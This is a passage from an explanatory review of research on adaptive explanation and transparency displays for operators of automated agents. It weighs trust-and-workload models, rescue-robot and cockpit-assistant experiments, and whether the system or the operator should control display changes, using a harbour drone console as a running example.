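When the robot recommends light armour, there is still a 30 per cent chance of gunmen. Following the advice takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, while heavy armour always takes seven. So without further evidence, people should reject advice to wear light armour and follow advice to wear heavy armour. The controller therefore tries to reduce trust in the first case and maintain it in the second.

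The calculation assumes that a person in a given state of trust is equally likely to follow right and wrong advice. So it includes the thermal images' effect on how often people follow the advice (bias, in the terms used for the students' decisions about Plan A), but not how the images can help people tell right advice from wrong (sensitivity). The controller therefore probably undervalues high transparency.

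### Choosing the next display

Finding the best action for every possible belief can take too much computation in a large problem. The Purdue team used an approximation called Q-MDP, which first solves an easier problem in which the controller can see the state. This gives a value Q(s, a), the total expected reward from taking action a in state s and making the best choices afterwards. Later rewards count for less, so a reward at the fifteenth building counts a little over a third as much as the same reward at the first.

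The controller then averages these values using its belief, and chooses the level of transparency with the highest average:

a* = the action with the largest Σ b(s) × Q(s, a)

This method assumes that all uncertainty about the operator will disappear after the next step, so it never chooses a display to learn more about the operator. For example, it would not show the harbour operator a short reason just to find out from the response whether the operator was overloaded.

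The more common alternative is a threshold rule, like the Army assistant's red and green lines, which would hide detail above an upper line and restore it below a lower one. The gap between the lines stops small fluctuations from switching the display back and forth. But the designer has to set the lines, and the rule doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be.

An example with invented numbers shows how a model can set the threshold. Suppose two harbour displays cause the following losses of time, in seconds, now and later.

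| Display | Cost if workload is low | Cost if workload is high |
|---|---|---|
| Show the reasoning | 10 | 16 |
| Hide the reasoning | 12 | 13 |

If p is the chance of high workload, the average loss is 10 + 6p seconds when the console shows the reasoning and 12 + p seconds when it hides it. Showing it is therefore better when p is below 0.4. The Q-MDP rule acts as a threshold here, but the threshold depends on the losses. If an interception adds 10 seconds to the loss from hiding the reasoning in both states, the console should show it whatever the workload.

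To set costs like these, the designer needs data on how each display affects people. The Purdue team estimated transition probabilities for 12 combinations of advice, previous result and transparency, and a different task would need new estimates. Without those data, a threshold rule is easier to build and explain.

### Why the policy often chooses the middle level

With ζ at 0.50, the policy never chooses high transparency. The penalties roughly explain why. When the robot recommends light armour, a drop from high to low trust saves about two seconds, while a rise from low to high workload adds about 2.3 seconds to the response. High transparency is usually more likely than the other levels to cause both changes. The slower response therefore outweighs the time saved, ignoring any effect on later buildings.

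Medium transparency also has an advantage over low transparency. In the fitted model, people under high workload are more likely to return to low workload when they see the sensor bar. The researchers suggest that people take longer to decide at the low level because it may not give them enough information. When the system advises light armour, the policy chooses medium transparency if trust and workload are both probably high.

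When the robot recommends heavy armour, the policy tries to keep trust high. Medium transparency is most likely to raise low trust. The policy uses low transparency when trust is probably high, workload is probably low and the robot's previous advice was right.

With ζ at 0.91 or 0.95, slower responses matter much less. The policy then chooses high transparency when the operator's trust is very likely to be high, so that people examine the evidence and do not follow the robot too readily, and it does so more widely at 0.95. This is the opposite of a rule that removes information once the operator seems comfortable with the agent. On the harbour console, a run of quick approvals would make the agent's reasoning more likely to appear.

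The policy also depends on knowing whether the robot's previous advice was right. In the game, the search revealed this within seconds, but at the harbour the operator might never learn whether Drone 2 would have found the boat sooner. The calculation also uses the robot's known accuracy of 70 per cent. The harbour agent might have been right 95 per cent of the time before the camera failed, but a controller using that figure would overestimate the agent's accuracy on every night mission afterwards.

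### Between the fixed displays

The researchers tested three versions of the policy in two further online studies, in which each person did three missions in random order. In the first study, the 100 people who remained after exclusions used fixed high transparency and the policies with ζ at 0.50 and 0.95. In the second, 97 people used fixed medium transparency, fixed high transparency and the policy with ζ at 0.91. The analysis also included the original 196 participants.

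Fixed high transparency led to the best decisions, followed by fixed medium and fixed low. Responses were faster with the low and medium displays than with the high one. All three adaptive policies fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both decision quality and speed. The policy with ζ at 0.91 led to better decisions but slower responses than fixed medium transparency. As ζ increased, results moved closer to those for fixed high transparency.

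The policies therefore let a designer tune the trade-off, but they did not beat every fixed display. Showing the images all the time was best for correct decisions alone. The differences across displays were highly significant for both measures, but those overall tests do not show that each adaptive policy differed from each fixed display. The only data for fixed low transparency also came from the original study, which had different participants.

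A mixture of displays could produce intermediate results even without a useful estimate of the operator's state. If a console showed the images before a random half of the buildings, decisions and speed would probably fall between those seen when the images are always shown and when they are never shown. A better test would compare the controller with a version that showed each level as often as the controller did, but at random times. Without that comparison, the studies cannot separate the benefit of choosing the right moment from the effect of showing an intermediate amount.

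The studies also did not check the hidden states independently. The controller used compliance and response time as inputs, and the results were scores for decisions and response time. A questionnaire after some of the buildings could have tested whether people felt overloaded when the model placed them in the high-workload state.

### When a slow response means careful reading

Examining seven thermal images takes time even for someone with nothing else to do. The model uses the same two response-time curves for every level of transparency, so it can overestimate workload when the operator is slow only because there is more to read. With ζ at 0.50, this could make the controller more likely to show less because the operator took time to examine what it had already shown.

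Slow responses can also be a sign that the operator is about to catch an error, as with the students who noticed the wrong diagnosis in Manzey's life-support experiment. If the harbour operator pauses over Plan A while trying to remember what the technician said, a controller that relies on response time would probably register overload. An operator who approves the plan in half a second would appear relaxed and trusting to the same controller.

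Fitting separate response-time curves for each level of transparency would remove part of this error, and the update formula could easily use them. Gaze data might also help by showing whether the operator was looking at the reasoning or at another vehicle during that time. Neither method would fully distinguish an operator who is thinking carefully from one who is confused.

The model also assumes that trust and workload change independently once the action is known, so at the start of a mission it multiplies 87 per cent by 69 per cent to get a 60 per cent chance that both are high. But time pressure can make people follow advice more often because they cannot check it. The model would count their agreement as trust, although they might reject the same advice if they had another minute to think.

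Evidence on how strongly trust and workload affect each other is mixed. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports evidence that cognitive load affects some of the ways people update their trust but not others. Other modellers assume the connection is weak enough to ignore. The Purdue team acknowledged this assumption as a limitation. They also acknowledged that they fitted the model to missions with fixed transparency, so it does not capture any effect of the rapid display changes the controller can make.

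### Later models from the same laboratory

The laboratory soon dropped the independence assumption for drivers. *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Akash, Jain and Misu, 2020) models people supervising a car that steers, accelerates and brakes but may need them to take over. Trust and workload each affect the next level of both. The controller can turn augmented-reality cues on or off, and the model includes the car's reliability, the traffic and the presence of pedestrians.

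The model also uses different observations, estimating trust from whether the driver leaves the automation on, and workload from whether the driver is looking at the road, a vehicle, a pedestrian, the pavement or something else. The controller can observe both continuously, so it does not have to wait for a response to a recommendation. But gaze is ambiguous in much the same way as response time, because a driver who looks around more may be supervising the car well.

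Williams, Yuh and Jain's *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* added people's confidence in their own ability to do the task as another influence on whether they rely on automation. The harbour operator might approve quickly because of low self-confidence, even without much trust in the agent. A model that omits self-confidence could then overestimate the operator's trust.

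The most recent model adapts to individuals. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, fitted separate parameters for each of 16 people in a driving simulator. The drivers passed through roadworks, could turn the automation on or off, and rated their trust, workload and perceived risk at intersections. Each state changes from one second to the next according to a simple rule. For workload, it is

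W(k + 1) = a × W(k) + b × d(k) + c

W(k) is the driver's workload at second k. The variable d(k) is 1 in roadworks and 0 elsewhere. The number a sets how much of the current workload carries over, b sets the effect of roadworks, and c allows for a steady drift. Trust and perceived risk have equations of the same form, with their own values of a, b and c. The model predicts that the driver will use the automation if trust is above a personal threshold, perceived risk is below a personal threshold, or workload is above a personal threshold.

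These thresholds are part of a model of the driver's behaviour, whereas display thresholds are set by a designer. They help to interpret ratings, because each person uses the scale differently. A trust rating of 0.6 is hard to interpret alone, but if the driver usually turns the automation on at 0.7, it suggests that the driver is close to using it.

The model fitted all three ratings well for nine of the 16 drivers. For 13 drivers, its predictions of whether the automation was on were correct at least 80 per cent of the time. For three of those 13, none of the predicted states crossed a threshold, so the model predicted no change. Workload helped to explain reliance for only one driver, perhaps because the drivers had no second task. The model treats trust, risk and workload as independent, an assumption based on earlier work by Akash that found only weak coupling between trust and workload.

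The model's predictions were worse on new data. For seven drivers whom the model had described well, Jeevanandam and Jain fitted it to the first half of each drive and tested it on the second. It correctly predicted use of the automation more than 80 per cent of the time for four drivers, but only 41 and 36 per cent for two others. It predicted all three ratings within the researchers' error limit for only one driver. The model cannot choose a display because it does not yet include transparency, which the researchers leave to future work.

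The driver whose accuracy fell to 41 per cent had reported no change in workload during the first half, so the model had no data on how that driver's workload changed and missed the changes in the second half. A harbour console trained on data from a quiet watch could likewise miss a change in its operator's workload when the sentry reported the boat.

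## Has adapting explanations to the operator improved results?

Even a rough estimate of the operator's state could be useful if a display that relied on it helped people make better decisions. Researchers have tested explanations that change with a person's workload, trust, performance, preferences or experience. These explanations often made people trust or like a system more, but less often improved their decisions. There is little evidence that they do better than a carefully chosen fixed display.

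### A rescue robot with three rules

In *Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork*, Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2023) had 60 people play an eight-minute online rescue game with a virtual robot. Each person moved a rescuer around a grid of 14 areas, looking for injured people to carry to safety. Mildly injured victims were worth three points and critically injured victims six, but the rescuer and the robot had to carry each critically injured victim together.

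When the robot found a victim or an obstacle, it suggested what to do and could add reasons. The researchers had based these reasons on the choices of nine people faced with the same dilemmas. In an example from *Tailoring User-Aware Agent Explanations to Properly Align Human Trust* (Vogel, 2022), one of three bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology about these robots, the robot suggests continuing to search instead of removing a rock. It explains that eight out of nine rescuers would do the same, that the rescuer is far away, and that it would have given different advice if the team had found more critical victims.

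One version of the robot varied its reasoning at random. The other three followed rules, and 15 people used each version.

| Robot adapted to | How it estimated this | When it gave more reasoning | Reliable differences from the random version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | The person's activity and the time pressure | When workload fell | Higher trust (3.77 against 3.43 out of 5) |
| Trust | Suggestions followed and rejected | When trust fell | Higher trust |
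| Performance | The actual score compared with a predicted one | When performance fell | Higher satisfaction with the explanations (4.23 against 3.74 out of 5), but a lower score (19.2 against 25.0) |

None of the three rules reliably changed the workload people reported. The workload and trust rules did not reliably change the score either.

These results are only suggestive. The researchers compared three robots with the random version on five measures, making 15 tests, and do not mention correcting for the number of tests. If the tests were independent and no rule had any effect, the chance of at least one result below the usual 0.05 threshold would still be about 54 per cent. The four statistically significant differences had p-values between 0.006 and 0.041, so none would meet the threshold of about 0.003 required by a strict correction.

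The trust result is especially fragile. Vogel compared 11 people who used the trust-adapted robot with 15 who used the random one and found no reliable difference in their trust ratings (3.71 against 3.46, p = .34). The published comparison, which apparently included four more people and used a different statistical test, just reached statistical significance (p = .041).

### What the workload rule measured

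Lei (2022), in *Using Human Workload to Adjust Agent Explanations in Human-agent Teamwork*, another of the bachelor's theses, gives the workload rule in full. Combining its equations gives

workload = 0.1 × time occupied + 0.4 × task switching + 0.25 × severity of the task + 0.25 × time pressure

Each part was a score from 0 to 1. If the total was 0.25 or less, the robot gave all its reasoning. Up to 0.5, it gave its confidence and its main reason, and up to 0.75, only its confidence. Above 0.75, it gave only the suggestion.

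Time pressure rose steadily during the game and fell by 0.1 whenever the team rescued a critical victim. A rise from 0 to 1 could by itself add 0.25 to the total, enough to remove one piece of reasoning. So the robot tended to give less detail as the game went on, whatever the person was doing.

The workload estimate had almost no correlation (−0.1) with how loaded people felt, so the rise in trust is weak evidence for adapting to workload. Lei suggests that people may have preferred a robot that followed a consistent rule to one that varied its explanations at random. The trust estimate was not much better. Its correlation with the trust questionnaire in Vogel's thesis was 0.19, which was not reliably different from zero.

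People who used the workload-adapted robot ignored 16 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 29 per cent for the random version (p = .02). This measures compliance, and the experiment did not score whether each suggestion was right. The two groups' game scores were almost the same, at 24.2 and 25.0.

Brain or heart signals might give a better estimate of workload. In *Evaluating Real-Time Adaptive Interfaces through EEG-derived and Self-reported Mental Workload Indicators*, Attygalle, Duraisamy and colleagues (2026) had 20 people use dashboards that adapt in real time and one that does not, mainly to learn how EEG measures of workload relate to people's own ratings. An answer would help designers choose a signal, but they would still need to test whether people make more correct decisions when the display responds to it.

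### How extra help lowered the score

Verhagen and colleagues think that giving more explanation to people who were doing badly lowered the score because reading the extra text took time. If a player takes too long to find the first victim and falls behind the predicted score, the robot adds more reasoning to its next suggestion. The clock keeps running while the player reads it, which leaves less time to search, so the player falls further behind and gets another long message. A player who starts well gets short messages and has more time for rescues, so the rule can turn a slow start into a lasting disadvantage.

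The extra seconds spent reading longer messages can add up. In Vogel's example, the fullest message has 48 words and the shortest has 19. At four words a second, the extra 29 words take about seven seconds to read, so over ten messages they would use more than one of the eight minutes. The group with the performance-adapted robot scored 5.8 points less on average, about the value of one critical victim.

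The researchers did not measure reading time, so this account is plausible but unconfirmed. The messages also differed in more than length. *Tailoring Agent Explanations According to Human Performance on Human-AI Teamwork* (Parlar, 2022), a poster for the thesis on this robot, reports that the robot also gave tips, reminders, encouragement and predictions of the outcome. Parlar, too, blames long and frequent messages under time pressure.

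The group with the random version should have included about as many weak players, so the lower average does not simply reflect weak players getting the most text. With only 15 people in each group, though, chance differences between the groups are likely.

The group that scored worst was also more satisfied with its explanations than the group with the random version. A designer relying on a satisfaction survey could have chosen the robot that led to the worst scores.

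### More help or less reading?

The performance and workload rules can conflict. A player with too much to do is likely to score badly, so the performance rule lengthens the messages, while the workload rule shortens them. The score does not show whether the player lacks information or time. Other signals are ambiguous in the same way.

| Signal | Why the operator may need more detail | Why the operator may need less |
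|---|---|---|
| Low score | Choosing badly for lack of information | Running out of time |
| Rejected advice | Cannot see the reason for it | Already knows why it is wrong |
| High workload | Working out something the display could show | Too much to read already |

Suppose the harbour operator has let several boats get away. If the operator keeps sending unsuitable drones, the words "needs thermal camera" could help. If the drones are suitable but leave late because the operator is busy with radio calls, more text would delay them further. The console could distinguish these cases by scoring wrong and late decisions separately.

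### Balancing what people like with what helps them

Performance was a more useful guide in an experiment that changed the form of the explanation instead of its length. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Tambwekar and colleagues asked people to direct a simulated self-driving car through a city with roadblocks. At each junction, an assistant suggested a direction and explained why. About 30 per cent of its suggestions were wrong, and the explanations for these mentioned an irrelevant feature, such as the weather, that participants had learned to look for.

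The explanation was a sentence, a picture with the important areas highlighted, or a decision tree (a diagram of yes-or-no questions leading to the suggestion). In a first study, 30 people used all three types. They liked sentences best and accepted wrong advice less often with them than with the highlighted pictures. They took longest with decision trees but made fewer mistakes in a row. People did not generally perform best with the type they preferred.

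In the second study, with 60 new participants, the assistant chose the type of explanation for each person. It recorded how often each type led to a wrong turn and how often the person asked not to see that type again. From these records it calculated two sets of probabilities, one favouring the types the person liked (P) and one favouring those that had led to correct turns (T). It then combined them:

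B = λ × P + (1 − λ) × T

The assistant drew the next explanation from B. A neural network predicted which way the person would turn, and the weight λ was the probability it gave to the correct turn. A high λ, such as 0.9, gave more weight to the person's preferences, while a low λ, such as 0.2, gave more weight to past performance.

For example, suppose someone likes highlighted pictures but makes fewer mistakes with sentences. The probabilities for sentences, pictures and trees might be 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 in P, and 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 in T. Lowering λ from 0.9 to 0.2 then reduces how often the assistant shows a picture from 64 to 22 per cent of the time, and increases how often it shows a sentence from 24 to 52 per cent.

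Each participant used this balanced method and one of four alternatives.

| Balanced method compared with | Wrong advice accepted | What people thought |
|---|---|---|
| Types chosen at random | Less (p = .03) | Better at meeting their preferences (p = .04) |
| Types chosen by preference alone | Less (p = .02) | Worse ratings during the task (p = .02) |
| Types chosen by performance alone | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
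| Sentences every time | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

Giving people only the explanations they liked led them to accept more wrong advice. But considering their preferences along with performance had no detectable benefit over considering performance alone, and the full method had no detectable benefit over always showing a sentence. These comparisons were small, with about 15 people each if the researchers divided the participants evenly, so they could have missed a real difference in either direction.

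The method also relied on data about the correct turn at every junction to record mistakes and set λ. An agent with this information in real use could just recommend the correct turn, but the harbour agent doesn't have it.

### Reasons for and against the advice

Changing an explanation's content according to the person's trust produced the largest gains in correct decisions. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants chose an answer, saw an AI's answer and stated confidence, and then made a final choice. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

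When the AI disagreed with their first answer, the doctors accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8 per cent if it was lower. In these cases, they also rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40 per cent if it was higher.

In one experiment, the AI gave reasons for its answer only when trust was 4 or lower. At those times, people rejected correct advice 13 to 31 per cent less often than people who never saw explanations, and their final accuracy was 10 to 19 per cent higher. In another experiment, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong only when trust was above 8. At those times, people accepted wrong advice 10 to 23 per cent less often, and their accuracy was 8 to 20 per cent higher.

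Showing explanations on every problem helped less than adapting them. When the AI always gave supporting reasons, the doctors' decisions were less accurate than with no explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people who always saw the AI's reasons came across many misleading ones and stopped trusting them. But for these experiments they report significance tests only against the version with no explanations, so it is less certain that adapting explanations works better than always showing them.

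The comparison may also be biased. The researchers assigned people to conditions at random but compared only the moments when trust was low or high. Because explanations can change trust, these moments may have come from different kinds of people in each condition. Accuracy over all the problems, which avoids this bias, also improved in almost all cases with the reasons against the advice, but by less.

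Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down, because those shown the supporting reasons had to wait 15 seconds before making a final choice. In a separate experiment with science questions, a 10-second pause after the AI's advice, with no explanation, made people less likely to accept wrong answers when their trust was high. When their trust was low, a 10-second message before the advice saying that the AI was thinking did not help.

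When trust is high, the Delft trust rule saves time by leaving out the reasons. Srinivasan and Thomason's rule would instead give a very trusting harbour operator a reason to doubt the next plan, such as its dependence on the thermal camera.

This rule would be difficult to use at the harbour, however, because the operator would have to rate the agent after every plan, often without feedback on the last one. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, but none of their methods predicted low and high trust accurately enough.

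### Experience and practice

Designers often assume that people need less explanation as they gain experience. Two student theses from Delft provide a little evidence on this.

In a master's thesis, *Exploring the effect of the information amount in explanation*, Zhou (2023) had 42 people play a rescue game with two robots, one of which gave more detailed explanations than the other. The amount of detail made no reliable difference to score, workload, trust or satisfaction, and its effect did not reliably depend on gaming experience. Ten of the 14 beginners preferred less detail, and none preferred more. This may be because beginners are still learning the controls and so have the least attention to spare for explanations. But many of the reasons people gave for their preferences had nothing to do with explanations, such as feeling that one robot moved faster.

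In the bachelor's thesis *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time*, Ibanez (2024) tested a firefighting robot with 40 students. For some students, the robot's explanations became shorter and more abstract each time the same kind of decision came up, while the rest always saw the full explanation. Trust, satisfaction and the rate at which people overruled the robot did not differ reliably between the groups. The students overruled only a few per cent of the robot's choices about who should decide, so there was little room to detect a difference. Ibanez did not report whether people made better decisions.

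### What is a fair comparison?

A rule can beat random variation without adapting to the individual. Suppose three displays give everyone average scores of 25, 22 and 16. Choosing between them at random averages 21, so a rule that soon settles on the first display does better, although it has found only the best display for the whole group. The balanced driving assistant could have gained this way, because sentences worked well for most people and it could learn to show them more often.

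Random variation may also annoy or confuse people, which would make almost any consistent rule score well by comparison on a trust questionnaire. The performance-adapted robot's low score is more striking because it did worse than a weak alternative.

The choice of comparison depends on what the researcher wants to find out.

| Adaptive explanations compared with | What a better result would show |
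|---|---|
| No explanations | Explanations help, but perhaps a fixed one would help as much |
| Explanations varied at random | The rule chooses better explanations on average |
| The same explanations at random times | Choosing the right moment helps |
| The best fixed explanation | Adapting is worthwhile |

The Purdue studies lacked the comparison in the third row. A researcher could make this comparison by recording the sequence of explanations one person receives and replaying it to someone else. None of the experiments described here did this. The rescue robot experiment came closest with its random version, but people may have seen more or less text in that version than in the adaptive ones.

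In an earlier rescue experiment, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022, *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*) divided 72 people among three robots with fixed communication styles and one that adapted. The first fixed robot was silent except when it needed help, the second reported what it was doing, and the third also explained why. The adaptive robot usually gave each kind of reason only once, and when less than five minutes remained it sent only the most important messages. It adapted to the situation but did not estimate the person's state.

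The type of robot had no reliable effect on team performance or reported workload. People trusted all three talkative robots more than the silent one, but they did not trust the adaptive robot reliably more than the other two. On tasks that required close cooperation, people answered 69 per cent of questions about the adaptive robot correctly, 71 per cent about the one that always explained itself and 56 per cent about the silent one. The improvement in accuracy over the silent robot was reliable only for the robot that always explained itself.

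The adaptive robot may still have an advantage, since it seems to have kept people almost as well informed with fewer messages. Fewer messages could give the harbour operator more time for the other vehicles. But the experiment did not show that the two robots were equally good, because groups of 18 people are too small to rule out a useful difference. The Purdue policies likewise did not beat every fixed display.

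A fixed display is a hard test for an adaptive one only if the designer has chosen it well, preferably using data from a separate group of people. Silva and colleagues found in their first study that sentences were the best type of explanation, then used them as the fixed comparison in their second. They argue that their balanced method is still useful because it performs about as well without requiring a designer to run such a study first. But they trained the neural network that sets λ partly on data from the first study, so the experiment did not test whether the method would work without it.

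## Does a display that changes by itself confuse its operator?

An adaptive display, unlike a fixed one, requires the operator to keep track of changes in the display as well as the vehicles. Few experiments have measured the effect of this extra demand. The Purdue controller was built using only data from missions with fixed displays, and those data couldn't show how a change in the display burdens the operator. Most of the evidence comes from adaptive automation, where the system changes how much of the work it does.

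### How a change can mislead

With practice, people learn where to look. Suppose the harbour operator is used to finding a drone's sensors on the third line under Plan A. If the console removes the first line to save space, an operator who glances at the third line will see the fuel figure instead. *Toward Guidelines for Designing Holistic Integrated Information Visualizations for Time-Critical Contexts*, a systematic review, recommends standard layouts and labels because they shorten searches and help people build a mental model of the display.

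If a console sometimes hides its cautions, a blank space can mean either that nothing is wrong or that a caution is hidden. Suppose the agent detects a weakness in one plan in ten, and the console prints a caution under those plans but hides all cautions half the time. Out of 100 plans, 90 have no caution and five have a hidden one, so about 5 per cent of blank spaces (five in 95) conceal a detected weakness. If the console printed "cautions hidden" whenever it was hiding them, the operator would know that the risk of a blank space concealing a detected weakness was 10 per cent at those times and zero otherwise.

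Mode confusion occurs when an operator mistakes one state of a system for another. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of 35 studies of adaptive automation, describes a more serious form. If the automation changes in a way people don't anticipate, they may fail to take over when they need to, because they expect the automation to deal with the problem.

The change itself also draws attention. The review of time-critical displays recommends using colour, shape, position and movement to point out new information, because people notice them quickly. A panel that opens beside Drone 1 draws the operator's attention in the same way, even if the operator is following the unlit boat on the other side of the map. A panel that closes may also draw attention, although it leaves less to read.

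The display may flip back and forth when workload is near a threshold. If the console hides the agent's reasoning whenever estimated workload exceeds 70 out of 100, successive readings of 69, 72, 68 and 71 change the display three times, although workload has hardly changed. Johnson describes a study in which the automation changed modes so often, or with so little apparent reason, that people wondered whether it was faulty and came to distrust it.

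Moving information does not always do harm. In *Procedure And Dynamic Display Relocation On Performance In A Multitask Environment*, Hancock (2007) tested experienced pilots on a simulated flight task. When automation took over tracking or fuel management, the display for that task shrank, and in some conditions it also moved to the edge of the screen. Pilots managed fuel better when the automated tracking display moved aside, while the position of the automated fuel display made no difference to their tracking. But these displays were for tasks the pilots had handed over, whereas the harbour operator still has to approve Plan A and needs the information about it.

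### A helicopter assistant that explained its help

Brand, Ebersoldt and colleagues (2018) studied a software agent that acts as an artificial co-pilot and adjusts its help to the crew's workload. In *Design And Experimental Validation Of Transparent Behavior For A Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent*, they warn that people may struggle to form a stable mental model of an assistant that keeps changing how it intervenes. They therefore made the agent explain its interventions and tested the effect in a simulator.

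The explanations improved situation awareness, and people saw the agent as more intelligent and more humanlike. In *Experimental Validation of Pilot Situation Awareness Enhancement Through Transparency Design*, Schmitt, Roth and colleagues report on the agent's mission planner, which proposes plans for several aircraft. Transparency improved situation awareness and performance there too, but the researchers could not confirm any change in trust.

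*Transparency for a Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent in a Manned–Unmanned Teaming Application* (Roth, Schulte and colleagues, 2020) covers both the planner and the help with managing the helicopter's systems. It again reports better situation awareness and performance. The three papers share researchers and subject matter, and may share data, so they are weaker evidence than three independent experiments.

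In their review, van de Merwe and colleagues describe the explanations as symbols for the events that justified an intervention, the projected outcomes and the uncertainty. With these symbols on the screen, people did better on factual questions about the situation and judged faster whether a proposed plan was valid. The people in the helicopter experiment were probably not military helicopter pilots, because the only subject-matter experts the review lists among its 17 experiments are nuclear operators, airline pilots and car drivers.

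The agent's help varied with the crew's workload, but the researchers decided whether it explained itself. The experiment therefore supports explaining changes in the agent's help to the crew, but it did not test varying those explanations automatically. Suppose the harbour agent launched Drone 1 without approval because alarms were accumulating. The helicopter results support showing a line such as "Launched automatically: four alarms open" on the console, but they don't show whether the console should hide that line when the operator is busy.

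### Help that escalates by rule

Fixed rules can make an adaptive system easier to predict. *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes a later version of the helicopter assistant, which leaves the crew alone for as long as possible and then escalates. One crew member flies the helicopter while the other plans the mission and directs several uncrewed aircraft.

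The assistant keeps a list of the tasks the mission requires and uses the crew's gaze, speech and use of the controls to infer which ones they are doing. Each task has scores for eight kinds of mental demand, such as taking in text or responding by hand. The assistant combines the scores of simultaneous tasks, allowing for conflicts between tasks that make the same kind of demand. It may intervene when the crew neglects a task, when it predicts a peak in workload, or when something critical happens, such as a system failure.

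| What the assistant infers | What it does |
|---|---|
| The crew has overlooked a problem but has the capacity to deal with it | Opens a dialog box and highlights the relevant objects on the display |
| Dealing with the problem would overload the crew | Offers a solution at the press of one button, or automates more of the task |
| The crew cannot cope and the risk is high or extreme | Does the task, announces it aloud and adds it to a list on the display |

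In one simulated mission, a pilot took off with enemy troops approaching. Flying and navigating took all the pilot's capacity, and the after-take-off checklist, which also switches on the helicopter's electronic defences, remained unfinished. The assistant then completed the checklist. The pilot rated this intervention 6 out of 7 for support and 5 out of 7 for how clear the assistant's strategy was.

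Trained military helicopter pilots rated 45 interventions in this way. They found 87 per cent useful and thought the type of intervention was appropriate in 93 per cent of cases, but they clearly understood the type in only 78 per cent. If each percentage covers all 45, the pilots did not clearly understand the type of about ten interventions, yet they rated the type appropriate in at least seven of those. Approval is therefore a poor test of whether people understand an adaptive system.

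Brand and Schulte credit the assistant with preventing the loss of the simulated helicopter several times, for example by lowering the landing gear just before touchdown. But they tested it with few pilots and did not compare it with a version that lacked these rules. To make the assistant easier to understand, they suggest announcing in advance how the crew and the agent will share tasks. A harbour console could similarly warn the operator before it hides the agent's reasoning.

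### Who should decide?

The case for operator control is that it makes the display predictable and gives the operator agency. An operator who opens a panel knows why it has appeared and where to look. Johnson cites experiments in which people under high stress used more active strategies and felt more confident when they controlled the automation themselves. When their own poor performance triggered the changes, they sometimes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety. Some people seem to worry that the system will take over as soon as they perform badly.

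Results from pilots are mixed. The second experiment in *On The Process Of Automation Transition In Multitask Human-Machine Systems* (Hancock, 2007) compared four ways of starting automation, using 32 experienced pilots. The pilots reported more fatigue when the system started the automation, and Hancock concludes that they also found multitasking more demanding.

In the experiment with moving displays, however, pilots tracked better when the system, rather than the pilot, started the automation of fuel management. When tracking was automated instead, pilots managed fuel more steadily if they had started the automation themselves. Hancock concludes that operators should generally start automation themselves unless incapacitated, but the better tracking when the system started it makes this conclusion less clear-cut.

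The case for system control is that choosing takes effort, and people may choose badly. In *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) asked students to pick out the lines on a screen and the tones that lasted less time than others, with an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time. In one experiment, 36 students could switch at will between four levels of automation, ranging from no help to an aid that answered unless they vetoed it. In the other, each of 32 students had one fixed level.

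Students with a fixed level generally distinguished the signals better than those with a choice. Thropp and colleagues suggest that students with a choice may have spent effort on switching, failed to notice that they needed help, or preferred a less effective way of working. But the comparison is weak because the researchers did not test the difference between the two experiments statistically. Also, the main averages for students with a choice include answers they gave before seeing the aid's advice, while the averages for the other students include only their final answers.

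There is better evidence that people's preferences differ from their needs. Among students with a fixed level, sensitivity (d′) was 2.27 for those who could only veto the aid's answers and 1.77 for those who answered first and then saw the aid's answer. Yet students who could choose their level used the veto level only 30 per cent of the time with one task and 41 per cent with two.

Unlike the harbour operator, who would choose how much to read, these students chose how much work to hand over. The closest evidence on displays comes from one experiment in which Tatasciore's students reported a higher workload after having to choose, although the conditions compared also differed in other ways.

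In Johnson's pooled results, adaptive automation reduced workload by about 0.50 standard deviations and improved performance by about 0.35, compared with fixed automation or manual control. These results do not show whether system-initiated or user-initiated changes are better, because the analysis counted both as adaptive. They also concern changes in who does the work, rather than in how much the display shows.

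Whether the console or the operator should control what the display shows depends partly on which has the relevant information. The console can count alarms more reliably than a busy operator can judge their own workload, but it cannot take account of the technician's remark. Even a console that normally adjusts the display automatically should therefore let the operator open the reasoning at any time.

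### The system proposes and the operator confirms

In mixed designs, the system detects that a change might help and leaves the decision to the operator. Johnson describes a system that would offer to step in by asking "shall I?". A design can require the operator's consent before the change, or go ahead unless the operator objects. Hancock's second experiment included a version of each, alongside automation started entirely by the system or entirely by the pilot.

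Asking for consent gives the operator another thing to notice. Hancock found that one consent procedure put pilots' tracking at a disadvantage when the warning was only visual and the automated task's display was in the centre. Visual warnings were also slightly more taxing than sounds or a combination of the two. The wording and timing of a request may therefore matter as much as who has the final say. In the experiment by Vogl and colleagues, the voluntary handoffs that improved aviators' comprehension likewise depended on a switch that changed colour, which a pilot could have missed.

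The designer also has to decide what happens if the operator doesn't answer. Suppose the harbour console prompts the operator for permission to hide the agent's reasoning just as the sentry reports the unlit boat. If silence counts as consent, the line about the thermal camera disappears because the operator is too busy to answer. Otherwise the screen stays crowded, but the operator can still find the line. Keeping the reasoning on screen is safer when an unnoticed mistake would do more harm than a few seconds of searching.

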